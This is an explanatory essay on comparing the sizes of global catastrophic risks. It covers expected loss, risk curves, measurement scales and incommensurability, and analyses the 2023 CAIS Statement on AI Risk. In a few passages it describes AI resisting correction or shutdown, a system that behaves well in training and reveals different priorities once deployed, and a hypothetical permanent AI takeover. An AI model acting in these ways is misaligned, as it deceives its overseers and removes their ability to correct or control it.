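# How to interpret comparisons of size between global catastrophic risks: AI, pandemics and nuclear war

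## What is being compared when AI, pandemics and nuclear war are ranked?

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that would severely harm people worldwide. Researchers who study such risks usually include pandemics, nuclear war, advanced artificial intelligence (AI), asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and severe climate change. Governments cannot give all of these the same money and attention, so people rank them. People also often explain the danger from AI, the newest on the list, by comparing it with pandemics or nuclear war.

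The best-known comparison of this kind is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. The people who signed it call for the world to treat "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, and they list this aim "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included prominent AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies.

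The signatories may have meant that the three dangers are equally large, or only that all three deserve the same priority, which would not require any view on which is larger. The statement's wording fits a claim about priority, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) placed the risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about size. Testing either claim requires knowing what "risk" covers.

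### Likelihood, severity and expected loss

A threat is anything that could cause the harm in question, such as a virus, a nuclear arsenal or an AI system. Likelihood is the probability that the threat will cause a particular harm within a stated period. Severity is how bad that harm would be if it happened. Risk combines the severity of the harms a threat might cause with the likelihood of each, so a very severe event can still be a small risk if it is unlikely enough. For example, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, estimates that an asteroid about three kilometres across could devastate the globe and perhaps end the human species, but that one arrives only about every ten million years.

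Expected loss puts likelihood and severity into one number. List every outcome the threat might bring about in the period, multiply each loss (L) by its probability (p), and add up the results:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pandemic that would kill 50 million people has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and another disaster that would kill 5 billion has a 0.01% chance. Each has an expected loss of 500,000 deaths a year, so the two risks are comparable by that measure, even though the pandemic is 100 times as likely and the other disaster would kill 100 times as many people.

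A probability also means little unless the period it covers is stated. *Pandemic risk*, a study of expected losses from influenza, cites a modelling exercise for the insurance industry that put the yearly chance of an outbreak on the scale of 1918 at 0.5% to 1.0%. If a yearly chance p stays constant, the chance of at least one such event in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That comes to 14% to 26% over thirty years, the period that Willis and colleagues had to cover, and 39% to 63% over a century. The same danger can therefore look negligible or about as likely as not, depending on the period a writer chooses. A constant chance is also a doubtful assumption for threats that people create. Willis and colleagues note that political and military leaders can change the level of nuclear risk very quickly.

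### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

Severity is a matter of degree, but writers on global catastrophic risk have named some of the most extreme levels, and the names are easy to confuse.

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Several forecasting studies set the threshold at more than 10% of the world's people within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the Black Death as a historical example, which killed about a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century and from which Europe recovered.

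Extinction is the death of all humans, though some surveys also count a fall to fewer than 5,000 survivors. This is far beyond the death of 10% of people. A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would still leave about 8 million alive. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford seem to have considered this difference when they estimated the risk from natural pandemics. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports that their median estimate of the chance before 2100 was 5% for a pandemic that killed over a billion people and 0.05% for one that caused extinction.

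An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as a permanent collapse of civilization. Jehn, Engler and colleagues mention a long-lasting global dictatorship as another example in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*. An existential catastrophe can happen without anyone dying. If AI systems permanently took power away from humans but kept them fed and comfortable, that would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not count as a global catastrophe if those are defined by the number of deaths.

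These are working definitions, and published ones differ considerably. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations office for disaster risk, lists several. An early definition, still widely used, sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation raised the threshold to the deaths of 10% of the world's population. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues, writing about climate change, raised it to 25%, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply.

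Sundaram and Mani call the thresholds of 10 million deaths and 10% of the world's population arbitrary, but the choice between them changes which events count as global catastrophes. By the highest estimate they give, the 1918 influenza killed 100 million people, or 5.4% of the world's population, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. Estimates of deaths from COVID-19 range from about 7 million to as many as 20 million, so whether it meets even the lower threshold depends on the estimate used. Cancer kills roughly 10 million people every year, as Willis and colleagues point out, so anyone who uses the lower threshold has to add that the event must be sudden or new.

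"Existential risk" also has no settled definition. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, and Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), both include the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the US Congress passed in 2022 and which appears in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, restricts the term to human extinction. People using these different definitions could agree on every fact about a permanent dictatorship run by AI and still disagree about whether it is an existential risk.

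### The three threats

A pandemic is an outbreak of disease that spreads across several countries and affects many people. A natural pandemic typically begins when a pathogen passes from animals to humans and then spreads from person to person. An engineered pandemic would begin with an altered pathogen, which might escape from a laboratory by accident or which a state or small group might release on purpose. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, but little evidence for judging the risk from laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens. A comparison that refers only to "pandemics" combines natural pandemics, which have a long record, with engineered ones, which have hardly any.

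The blast, heat and radiation of a nuclear war would kill people in and around the targets, hundreds of millions of them in the worst cases that Willis and colleagues describe. Smoke from burning cities could then rise into the upper atmosphere and dim the sunlight for years. Harvests would fail, and famine could kill billions more, many of them in countries that were not attacked. Scientists understand the direct effects well, but the effects on climate and food are harder to predict, partly because modelling teams disagree about how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise.

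The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. Comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war mostly concern malicious use and loss of control, which the report classes as a malfunction.

In misuse, people use AI to cause destruction, for instance by developing a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In loss of control, AI systems pursue goals that conflict with what people intended, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Grey and Segerie describe one version in which a system behaves well during training and shows different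 priorities only once it is in use and capable enough to act on them.

There is much more historical evidence about some of these threats than others. *Post-COVID-19* (2024) counts close to twenty major pandemics since the year 1, from the Antonine Plague of 165 to COVID-19. *Global health 2050*, a report on how to reduce premature death, finds at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between 1918 and COVID-19. That is enough to estimate how often moderate pandemics occur, but it helps much less with the worst ones. *Pandemic risk* lists six influenza pandemics since the 1700s that killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's people, and the 10% threshold is more than a hundred times higher.

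Nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, against a country that had none. No two states have ever fired nuclear weapons at each other. The 81 years since then without a nuclear war are some evidence that the yearly risk is low, but not strong evidence. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had about a 44% chance of getting through those years without one.

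AI has caused no catastrophe so far. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on records up to the end of August 2026, describes smaller incidents that harmed people's rights, physical safety and economic assets. Such incidents may not help us estimate the chance of extinction, since a faulty or misused product may have little in common with a system beyond human control.

### Four questions for any comparison

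Anyone who hears that two of these risks are comparable can ask which event the speaker means, which measure, which period, and whose estimate.

Most of the confusion is about which event is meant. The 2023 statement concerned extinction from AI. The AI chapter of the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers the use of AI in military decision-making, so a reader who took its "AI risk" to mean extinction from AI would be comparing two different things. The report has no chapter on pandemics. The threats also overlap. If someone used an AI system to design a pathogen and released it, the deaths could be counted under AI or under pandemics, and a careless ranking would count them twice. Willis and colleagues discuss synthetic biology under pandemics, but also list the worsening of pandemics, nuclear war and climate change among the main consequences of AI.

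Estimates of volcanic risk can differ widely because they cover different outcomes. Sundaram and Mani cite an argument that the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century is as high as 1 in 6, and they take the contrast with Ord's 1 in 10,000 as a sign that he greatly underestimates the danger. But Ord was estimating the chance that an eruption would cause an existential catastrophe. Many eruptions could threaten civilisation without permanently ending its prospects, so both figures could be right.

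The speaker may be comparing likelihood, severity or expected loss, and the loss need not be deaths. Willis and colleagues also considered damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. If only deaths were counted, an AI catastrophe that brought down most governments but killed few people would rank below a bad influenza year.

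Estimates being compared must cover the same period. The Oxford participants considered the period from 2008 to 2100, Ord considers the next hundred years, and Willis and colleagues consider the next thirty. A definition that requires the deaths to occur within five years could also exclude slow processes entirely. For example, Willis and colleagues allow for the possibility that AI works its way into critical infrastructure and gradually weakens civilisation.

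The estimates also differ in who made them and what evidence those people had. The Oxford figures came from an informal survey of people who had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophic risk. Ord's figures are one philosopher's judgement. The insurance figure for influenza came from a model of a disease that has caused outbreaks for centuries. For AI, Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about likelihood or consequences, and little rigorous modelling to compensate. Anyone who compares a probability for AI with one for influenza is therefore comparing a figure based almost entirely on the judgement of whoever gave it with one based at least partly on past outbreaks.

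## What can it mean to say that one risk is comparable to another?

Two people can agree on the event, the period and the source of the figures and still mean different things when they call two risks comparable. In the weakest sense, the word means only that someone could measure both risks on one scale, as one can compare a mouse with an elephant by weight. People usually mean that the risks have a similar probability, severity or expected loss. A looser claim is that they are of the same order of magnitude, meaning they differ by less than a factor of about ten. "Comparable" can also describe priority rather than size, when someone thinks the two risks deserve the same rank in a government's decisions about what to act on.

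An invented example helps to keep these meanings apart. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that the period is the next hundred years. Risk A is a 4% chance of a disaster that kills 10% of people, or 800 million. Risk B is a 0.4% chance of a disaster that kills everyone. The expected deaths are:

A: 0.04 × 800 million = 32 million

B: 0.004 × 8 billion = 32 million

| Meaning of "comparable" | Does it hold for A and B? |
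|---|---|
| Measurable on one scale | Yes. Both have a probability and a number of deaths. |
| Similar probability | No. A is ten times as likely. |
| Similar severity | No. B would kill ten times as many people. |
| Similar expected loss | Yes, if the loss is deaths. |
| Same order of magnitude | Yes for expected deaths. No for probability or severity, where the gap is a full factor of ten. |
| Same rank as a matter for action | These figures do not settle it. |

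Someone who calls A and B comparable and someone who says that they differ tenfold can therefore both be right.

Two risks with the same probability and severity have the same expected loss. If their probabilities and severities are only of the same order of magnitude, their expected losses can differ by more than an order of magnitude, because the gaps multiply. For example, if one risk is five times as likely as another and would kill five times as many people, each gap is below a factor of ten, but the expected deaths differ by a factor of 25.

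Similar severity is especially hard to define when one outcome is extinction. The AI researcher Samuel Marks used the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall, in the blog post *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), asked what those other outcomes could be. If severity is measured by deaths, only a disaster that killed nearly everyone would qualify. If it also covers losses such as the permanent end of human self-government, more outcomes might qualify, but then the speaker has to say which ones.

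### Risk as a curve

Many people define risk as expected loss, which makes two risks equal if their expected losses are equal. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an online engineering textbook, gives "probability multiplied by consequences" as an often-used definition. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) calls that definition misleading because it equates an unlikely disaster that does great damage with a likely one that does little. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence.

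They define a risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list in which each line gives a scenario (sᵢ), its probability (pᵢ) and the damage it would do (xᵢ). The scenarios must not overlap, so an analyst has to enter a virus designed with AI under either "AI" or "pandemics". Benthall would presumably enter it under pandemics, since he argues that the direct hazard in that case is the virus.

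We can turn the list into an exceedance curve by sorting the scenarios from least to most damaging and adding up their probabilities, starting with the most damaging. Suppose that a threat has a 10% chance of killing 10 million people, a 2% chance of killing 100 million and a 0.1% chance of killing 1 billion, and that at most one of these will happen. The chance of more than 100 million deaths is then 0.1%, the chance of more than 10 million is 2.1%, and the chance of any deaths at all is 12.1%. On a graph, with deaths along the bottom and probability up the side, these figures make a descending staircase. Real disasters can also fall between these death tolls, so Kaplan and Garrick draw a smooth curve through the staircase. Engineers call the version for deaths an FN curve. According to TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, they often use logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal multiples,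 so that they can compare a wide range of scenarios.

A and B have one scenario each, so each of their curves has a single step. The curve for A stays at 4% from zero to 800 million deaths, then drops to zero because A cannot kill more people than that. The curve for B stays at 0.4% up to 8 billion deaths. On linear axes, the area under an exceedance curve equals the expected loss, which is 32 million deaths for both A and B.

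The two curves cross at 800 million deaths. A is ten times as likely as B to kill more than any given number of people below 800 million, but only B can kill more than 800 million.

### When one risk is greater without qualification

Statisticians have a strict test for whether one uncertain loss is larger than another. As *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) defines it, a loss Y is larger than a loss X in "stochastic order" if, for every level x,

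P(X > x) ≤ P(Y > x)

On the graph, this means that the curve for Y is nowhere below the curve for X. Y is then at least as likely as X to exceed any given level of loss, so it ranks at least as high whether someone cares more about moderate disasters or extreme ones. *Ordering and Inequalities for Mixtures on Risk Aggregation* (2020) notes that almost all risk measures used in practice respect this order. None of those measures would put X above Y.

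Neither A nor B passes this test against the other. If B's probability rose from 0.4% to 1%, its expected deaths would rise to 80 million, two and a half times A's. The curves would still cross, because A would still be more likely than B to kill more than 100 million people. An extinction risk such as B is greater than A without qualification only if its curve is nowhere below A's, which requires it to be at least as likely as A, at 4%.

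If two different risks have the same expected loss, their curves must cross. If one curve were nowhere below the other and somewhere above it, the area under it would be larger, and so would the expected loss. This is why *Infinite-mean models in risk management* describes stochastic order as not very useful for risks with the same mean. Saying that two threats have equal expected losses therefore leaves open which is greater by other measures.

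When curves cross, the order depends on the measure. By the chance of more than 100 million deaths, A is the greater risk, at 4% against 0.4%. By the chance of more than 1 billion deaths, B is greater, at 0.4% against zero. Two standard measures from finance also disagree:

- Value at risk, at the 99% level, is the smallest loss that the outcome has at most a 1% chance of exceeding. For A it is 800 million deaths. For B it is zero, because B has less than a 1% chance of killing anyone.
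- Expected shortfall, at the same level, is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. For A it is again 800 million deaths. For B it is 3.2 billion, because everyone dies in four-tenths of those cases and nobody dies in the rest.

A planner who relied on value at risk would ignore B, while one who relied on expected shortfall would treat it as four times as large as A. The results differ because the two measures handle spread differently. *Ordering and Inequalities for Mixtures on Risk Aggregation* points out that expected shortfall respects "convex order", while value at risk does not. If two risks have the same expected loss, convex order ranks the more spread-out one as larger. B is more spread out than A because it has a small chance of an enormous loss.

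Estimates for real threats can cross in the same way. The Oxford participants' estimates for natural pandemics, 5% for more than a billion deaths and 0.05% for extinction, are two points on a curve. A forecaster might accept these estimates and also give AI a 1% chance of causing extinction before 2100 and almost no chance of killing a billion people in any other way. The AI curve would then be lower than the pandemic curve at a billion deaths and twenty times as high at extinction. This forecaster could truthfully call pandemics the greater risk, based on the chance of a billion deaths, or AI the greater risk, based on the chance of extinction.

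Kaplan and Garrick thought even a whole curve was too simple when analysts are unsure of the probabilities. They proposed a family of curves, each for a different degree of confidence. An analyst is 90% confident that damage at or above a given level happens no more often than the 90% curve shows. When there is little evidence, the curves in a family lie far apart. The families for two threats may then overlap so much that nobody can tell which threat is greater, even if everyone agrees on a single measure.

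The list also includes an entry for scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. That no such scenario has happened so far is at least some evidence about how probable they are. For a threat as new as advanced AI, these scenarios could account for a large part of the total risk, and their absence so far is weaker evidence than it would be for a technology with a long record.

Even perfect curves would not show which risk to prioritise. Kaplan and Garrick argued that we can judge whether a risk is acceptable only by considering it alongside the costs and benefits of the available options. Suppose that one programme would cut the probability of A by a quarter, and that another, at the same cost, would cut the probability of B by a hundredth. The first would prevent 8 million expected deaths and the second 320,000, although A and B have the same expected loss.

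### "Worse", "much worse" and "ten times worse"

Paté-Cornell observes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that qualitative assessments generally describe risks with adjectives, such as "small" or "bigger than" another, while quantitative ones can give the probabilities of a risk's outcomes. Some of these adjectives need more measurement than others. The psychologist Stevens classified scales by what their numbers mean in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), and three of his types correspond to three ways of saying that one thing is worse than another.

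An **ordinal scale** gives only an order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but the step from 1 to 2 need not be the same size as the step from 9 to 10. An ordinal scale of badness would let us say that one risk is worse than another, but not that it is much worse. Opinion surveys often produce ordinal scales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of people rating their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, where there is no obvious reason to think the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. If people rated their worry about asteroids at 4, AI at 5 and nuclear war at 6, we could not conclude that AI lies halfway between the other two.

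Averages are also unreliable on ordinal scales. Stevens warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal. Expected loss is a kind of average, so multiplying a probability by a severity score from 1 to 5 does not yield an expected loss. This is a problem for the risk matrices that many governments use.

On an **interval scale**, such as Celsius, the steps are equal but the zero is set by convention. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as between 20 and 30, but an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30. An interval scale lets us call one outcome "much worse" than another, in the sense that the gap between them is larger than the gap between two other outcomes.

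A **ratio scale** has equal steps and a true zero, as with mass, length or temperature in kelvins. We can call one thing "ten times worse" than another only if we measure both on a ratio scale. Stevens added that only ratio scales allow logarithms, so "same order of magnitude" also makes sense only on a ratio scale. Probabilities and numbers of deaths are both on ratio scales, so we can say that risk A is ten times as likely as risk B and that B would kill ten times as many people as A.

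If catastrophe B would kill ten times as many people as catastrophe A, it would be ten times worse only if badness grows in proportion to the number of deaths. Someone who also counts the loss of all future generations may think that B would be far more than ten times worse. Someone who counts only deaths, but thinks that each additional death matters slightly less than the one before, would think B less than ten times worse.

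However, one catastrophe could be ten times worse than another even if there is no true zero for how good the world is. Stevens pointed out that calendar dates form an interval scale, so no date is twice another, but the periods between dates form a ratio scale. Similarly, if we could place possible futures on an interval scale from worse to better, we could measure the loss from each catastrophe as the distance between the future it would cause and the one the world would otherwise have had, and one loss could be ten times another.

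### Outcomes that resist precise ranking

A and B are easy to put on one scale because both do harm by killing people. Kaplan and Garrick allowed for several kinds of damage, such as lost lives and lost property, by replacing the curve with a surface. Each point gives the probability that deaths will exceed one level and property losses will exceed another. The surface keeps the two kinds of harm separate, so anyone who wants an overall ranking still has to decide how much property loss is as bad as a given number of deaths.

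A comparison of nuclear war with AI might include a war that kills 2 billion people but leaves the survivors free to rebuild, and a takeover in which AI systems gain permanent control of the world without killing anyone. The war is worse in terms of deaths, and the takeover is worse for human freedom. The comparison becomes difficult only when we ask which is worse overall.

Some philosophers think such questions may have no ordinary answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* explains that two such things cannot be placed even on an ordinal scale, because no pair of numbers could represent their ranking. If the war and the takeover were incommensurable, they would not be comparable in severity even in the weakest of the six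 senses.

The main argument that such cases exist is the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz illustrated it with a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and Ruth Chang gave the argument its name. Applied to the two catastrophes, it goes as follows:

1. Neither the war nor the takeover is worse than the other.
2. A slightly milder war, which kills a thousand fewer people, is less bad than the original war.
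3. The slightly milder war is not less bad than the takeover.
4. If the original war and the takeover were equally bad, anything less bad than the war would also be less bad than the takeover. By steps 2 and 3, the milder war is a counterexample, so they are not equally bad.

So neither outcome is worse than the other, and they are not equal. This conclusion follows from the steps, so critics have to reject step 1 or step 3. Some say that one outcome is worse, or that the two are equal, but we don't know which. The argument is stronger when more facts seem unlikely to settle the question. In this example we know exactly how many people die and who rules afterwards, yet many people would still hesitate to say which outcome is worse.

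Most philosophers had assumed that if two things are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the Trichotomy Thesis and rejects it. She proposed a fourth relation, being "on a par", which holds between some comparable things when neither is better and they are not equally good. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and their achievements are too different to be exactly equal, but it still makes sense to compare their creativity.

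To support this, she asks us to imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, beginning with Michelangelo and ending with someone plainly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference of one kind cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. So Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up the series to Michelangelo. The same reasoning would apply to the war. If it killed only a hundred people, it would clearly be less bad than the permanent loss of human self-government, and we can get from that small war to the large one by adding a few deaths at a time.

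Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". The argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing all of them does. Small steps can each seem acceptable and still lead to a false conclusion.

Another way to allow for imprecision would be to give each outcome a range of badness scores and treat two outcomes as on a par when their ranges overlap. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges cannot represent parity. Suppose we make both the war and the takeover slightly milder. Each milder version is less bad than its original, so its range lies entirely below the original's. Suppose also that the milder war is on a par with the original takeover, and the milder takeover with the original war. The milder war's range must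 then overlap the original takeover's range, which lies entirely above the milder takeover's, so the top of the milder war's range is higher than the top of the milder takeover's. By the same reasoning, the top of the milder takeover's range is higher than the top of the milder war's, which is a contradiction.

### The reply that the comparison is vague

The main rival to both incomparability and parity is the view that "worse" is vague. "Bald" is vague because some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the question. John Broome defends this view of "worse" in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability*, using "redder" as his model. Pure red is redder than a reddish orange, and a bluish purple is not, but some shades between red and purple are neither definitely redder than the orange nor definitely not.

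According to Broome, we could make a vague word precise in several acceptable ways. The war is worse than the takeover on some of these and the takeover is worse on others, but one of the three usual relations holds on each. Steps 1 and 3 of the small-improvement argument are then neither true nor false, so the argument does not establish any relation beyond those three.

Broome once made a more ambitious argument that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. It relied on his "collapsing principle" that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers to spend his holidays in large countries but otherwise does not care about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not better than France, and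 it is indefinite whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, but that would be true only if France were definitely large.

Broome still regards the principle as some evidence for his view, because he thinks it may hold in most ordinary cases. He also points out that hard comparisons seem to come in degrees. As we imagine the war killing fewer people, it seems to get gradually closer to being less bad than the takeover. Vagueness explains this easily, since the war counts as less bad on more of the acceptable ways of making the word precise. The gradual change is harder to explain if there is a range of death tolls for which the war is definitely neither worse nor less bad.

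Chang replies in the same book that hard comparisons differ from borderline cases of baldness. If it is unclear whether a man is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and nothing remains to settle. But if we stipulate that one career is better than another, the question of which is really better remains open. Her reply seems strong when applied to the war and the takeover. A committee can settle how its members use the term "global catastrophe" by deciding that it requires the deaths of 10% of humanity, but it could not settle by decree whether losing 2 billion lives is worse than losing self-government forever.

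The dispute also affects what a government may reasonably do. Suppose it is hard to say whether a programme to prevent the war is better than a programme to prevent the takeover, and would be just as hard if the war programme were slightly less effective. A government with the original war programme might exchange it for the takeover programme, and later exchange that for the weaker war programme. Neither exchange seems wrong by itself, but the government ends up with a plainly worse programme than it started with. On Broome's view, it must have made a mistake, because no single way of making "better" precise would justify both exchanges. Chang thinks such a sequence can be rational.

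## Does "alongside pandemics and nuclear war" mean equally severe?

People could sign the 2023 statement without deciding whether an AI catastrophe would be worse than a nuclear war. Its one sentence is a recommendation about what the world should work on and contains no probability, death toll or date. Many readers still took it to mean that the three dangers are about equally large.

### The wording

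The grammatical subject of the sentence is an activity, "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", which the signatories say "should be a global priority". The sentence could end there, but it goes on to list this activity "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Pandemics and nuclear war are dangers rather than activities, so readers have to infer that the world should work on mitigating them too.

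"Alongside" groups items without ranking them. A doctor who tells a patient to make sleep a priority alongside diet and exercise isn't claiming that all three matter equally. The signatories also call for "a" global priority, which need not be the highest, and "such as" means the list could include other dangers, such as climate change. "Mitigating" doesn't imply a minimum severity, because people can mitigate small risks as well as large ones.

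The word "other" implies that extinction from AI is itself a societal-scale risk. That is a claim about size, but it is hardly controversial, because extinction would end every society.

In the sentence, "extinction" applies only to AI. "Pandemics" isn't limited to those that would kill everyone, so it also covers COVID-19, which killed well under 1% of the world's people. Extinction would kill hundreds of times as many. Taken literally, the sentence lists the worst outcome from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear wars of any size, so "equally severe" is one of the less natural readings.

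The table applies the six meanings of "comparable" to the sentence.

| Meaning of "comparable" | Does a signatory have to accept it? |
|---|---|
| Measurable on one scale | Only loosely. All three count as "societal-scale", but the sentence gives no measure. |
| Similar probability | No. There is no probability and no period. |
| Similar severity | No. The wording points the other way, since only AI comes with the word "extinction". |
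| Similar expected loss | No. |
| Same order of magnitude | No, although the choice of examples suggests it. |
| Same rank as a matter for action | In part. All three belong among the world's priorities, but their order is open. |

Signatories can disagree about whether AI is a larger risk than natural pandemics without contradicting the statement. Suppose one signatory puts the chance of extinction from AI before 2100 at 0.1% and another puts it at 50%. With 8 billion people alive, the expected deaths are 8 million and 4 billion. If both also accept the Oxford participants' 5% chance of a natural pandemic that kills over a billion people, the expected deaths from natural pandemics are at least 50 million. By that measure, the first signatory thinks AI is a smaller risk than natural pandemics, and the second thinks it is far larger.

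### What is said and what is implied

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker implies. In his best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy, and mentions only that the student has good English and attends tutorials regularly. Readers conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, although the professor hasn't said so. They assume that a helpful referee would include the relevant information, and that the professor most likely left it out because it was unfavourable.

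Readers of the 2023 statement can reason in a similar way. Its first twelve words are a complete recommendation, so they can infer that the other ten were added for a reason. The organisers could have named road accidents, which kill over a million people a year, but they chose two of the most feared dangers. A reader may well conclude that they meant pandemics and nuclear war to show how large the risk from AI is. People also tend to assume that the largest problems deserve the highest priority, so they easily read a claim about priority as a claim about size.

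Grice proposed testing for implications of this kind by checking whether the speaker can cancel them without contradiction. A signatory could add "although AI is a much smaller risk than either", or "much larger", and the result would be odd but consistent. The statement therefore at most implies that the risks are equal in size, and does not assert it. However, a signatory could not coherently call for mitigating the risk of extinction from AI and then add that there was no such risk.

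Comments from the public show that some people read the CAIS statement as comparing the sizes of the risks, though it makes no such comparison. Using a poll of 2,407 US adults that the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran in early June 2023, Elsey and Moss (2023) estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed (*US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*). Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample for their reasons. In that sample, 31.2% disagreed, and 36% of those who disagreed said that other priorities were more important (*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*). One wrote "Not sure the risks are all equivalent", and another wrote "It's not nuclear war bad".

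Rethink Priorities suggests three ways in which people may have understood the comparison: that AI is just as important as the other risks, that it is in roughly the same class, or only that it belongs in a general portfolio of risks. The survey cannot show how common each reading is, because the researchers analysed only the comments of people who disagreed, and those who hear a strong claim are presumably more likely to disagree. Many also had other reasons, such as that AI would not cause extinction (23.4%) or that it was not a threat yet (21.6%).

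### What the organisers and signatories meant

In a short preamble, the Center for AI Safety explained the statement's purpose without comparing AI to pandemics or nuclear war. It wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that it wanted to overcome this obstacle and "open up discussion". It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared the concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. A researcher who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet until they learn that respected colleagues also worry.

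This purpose fits what David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians. He said that he had initiated the statement, and that for most of his time in the field extinction was taboo and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told the *New York Times* that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that Hendrycks and his colleagues kept the statement to 22 words to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or the remedies. Hendrycks said that a long menu of proposed interventions would have diluted the message.

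In the Center for AI Safety's press release, Hendrycks also gave reasons for mentioning pandemics and nuclear war. He argued that the public had paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19, so it was not too early to prepare for AI. He added that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that the dangers of future AI needed "the same level of effort". These points are about timing and effort, so neither requires the risks to be equally large. But the Center's headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", so the idea that the risks are equally severe, which goes beyond the statement's text, came partly from its publisher.

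More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of publication, 30 May 2023. Some had worked for years on the other dangers. The Center for AI Safety's list includes Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for his research on nuclear winter. It seems unlikely that they meant to make nuclear war a lower priority. Hendrycks made a similar point about the present harms of AI, such as bias and misinformation. TIME quoted him as writing that societies can manage several risks at once.

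A few signatories have explained their views, which differ widely. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, two days after the statement was published, that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought it posed a risk similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had believed the statement said this when he signed it. He would put all three "in the same bucket" and considered spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics "a really low bar". After seeing the headlines, he concluded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" rather than to the comparisons.

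Schneier mistook the implied claim for the main one and overlooked the word that rules out his own view. To him, the comparison also made AI sound less dangerous. Someone who thinks pandemics are serious but survivable may conclude the same about AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work on the dangers of superintelligent AI, signed the same sentence despite holding the opposite view. In their 2025 book, *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, they call the sentence "a severe understatement". They expect everyone to die if any company or country builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nobody who holds that view would consider an ordinary pandemic or even most nuclear wars equally severe. Schneier later praised their book as a sober account of "the very real risks of AI", but this does not tell us whether he has changed his mind about extinction.

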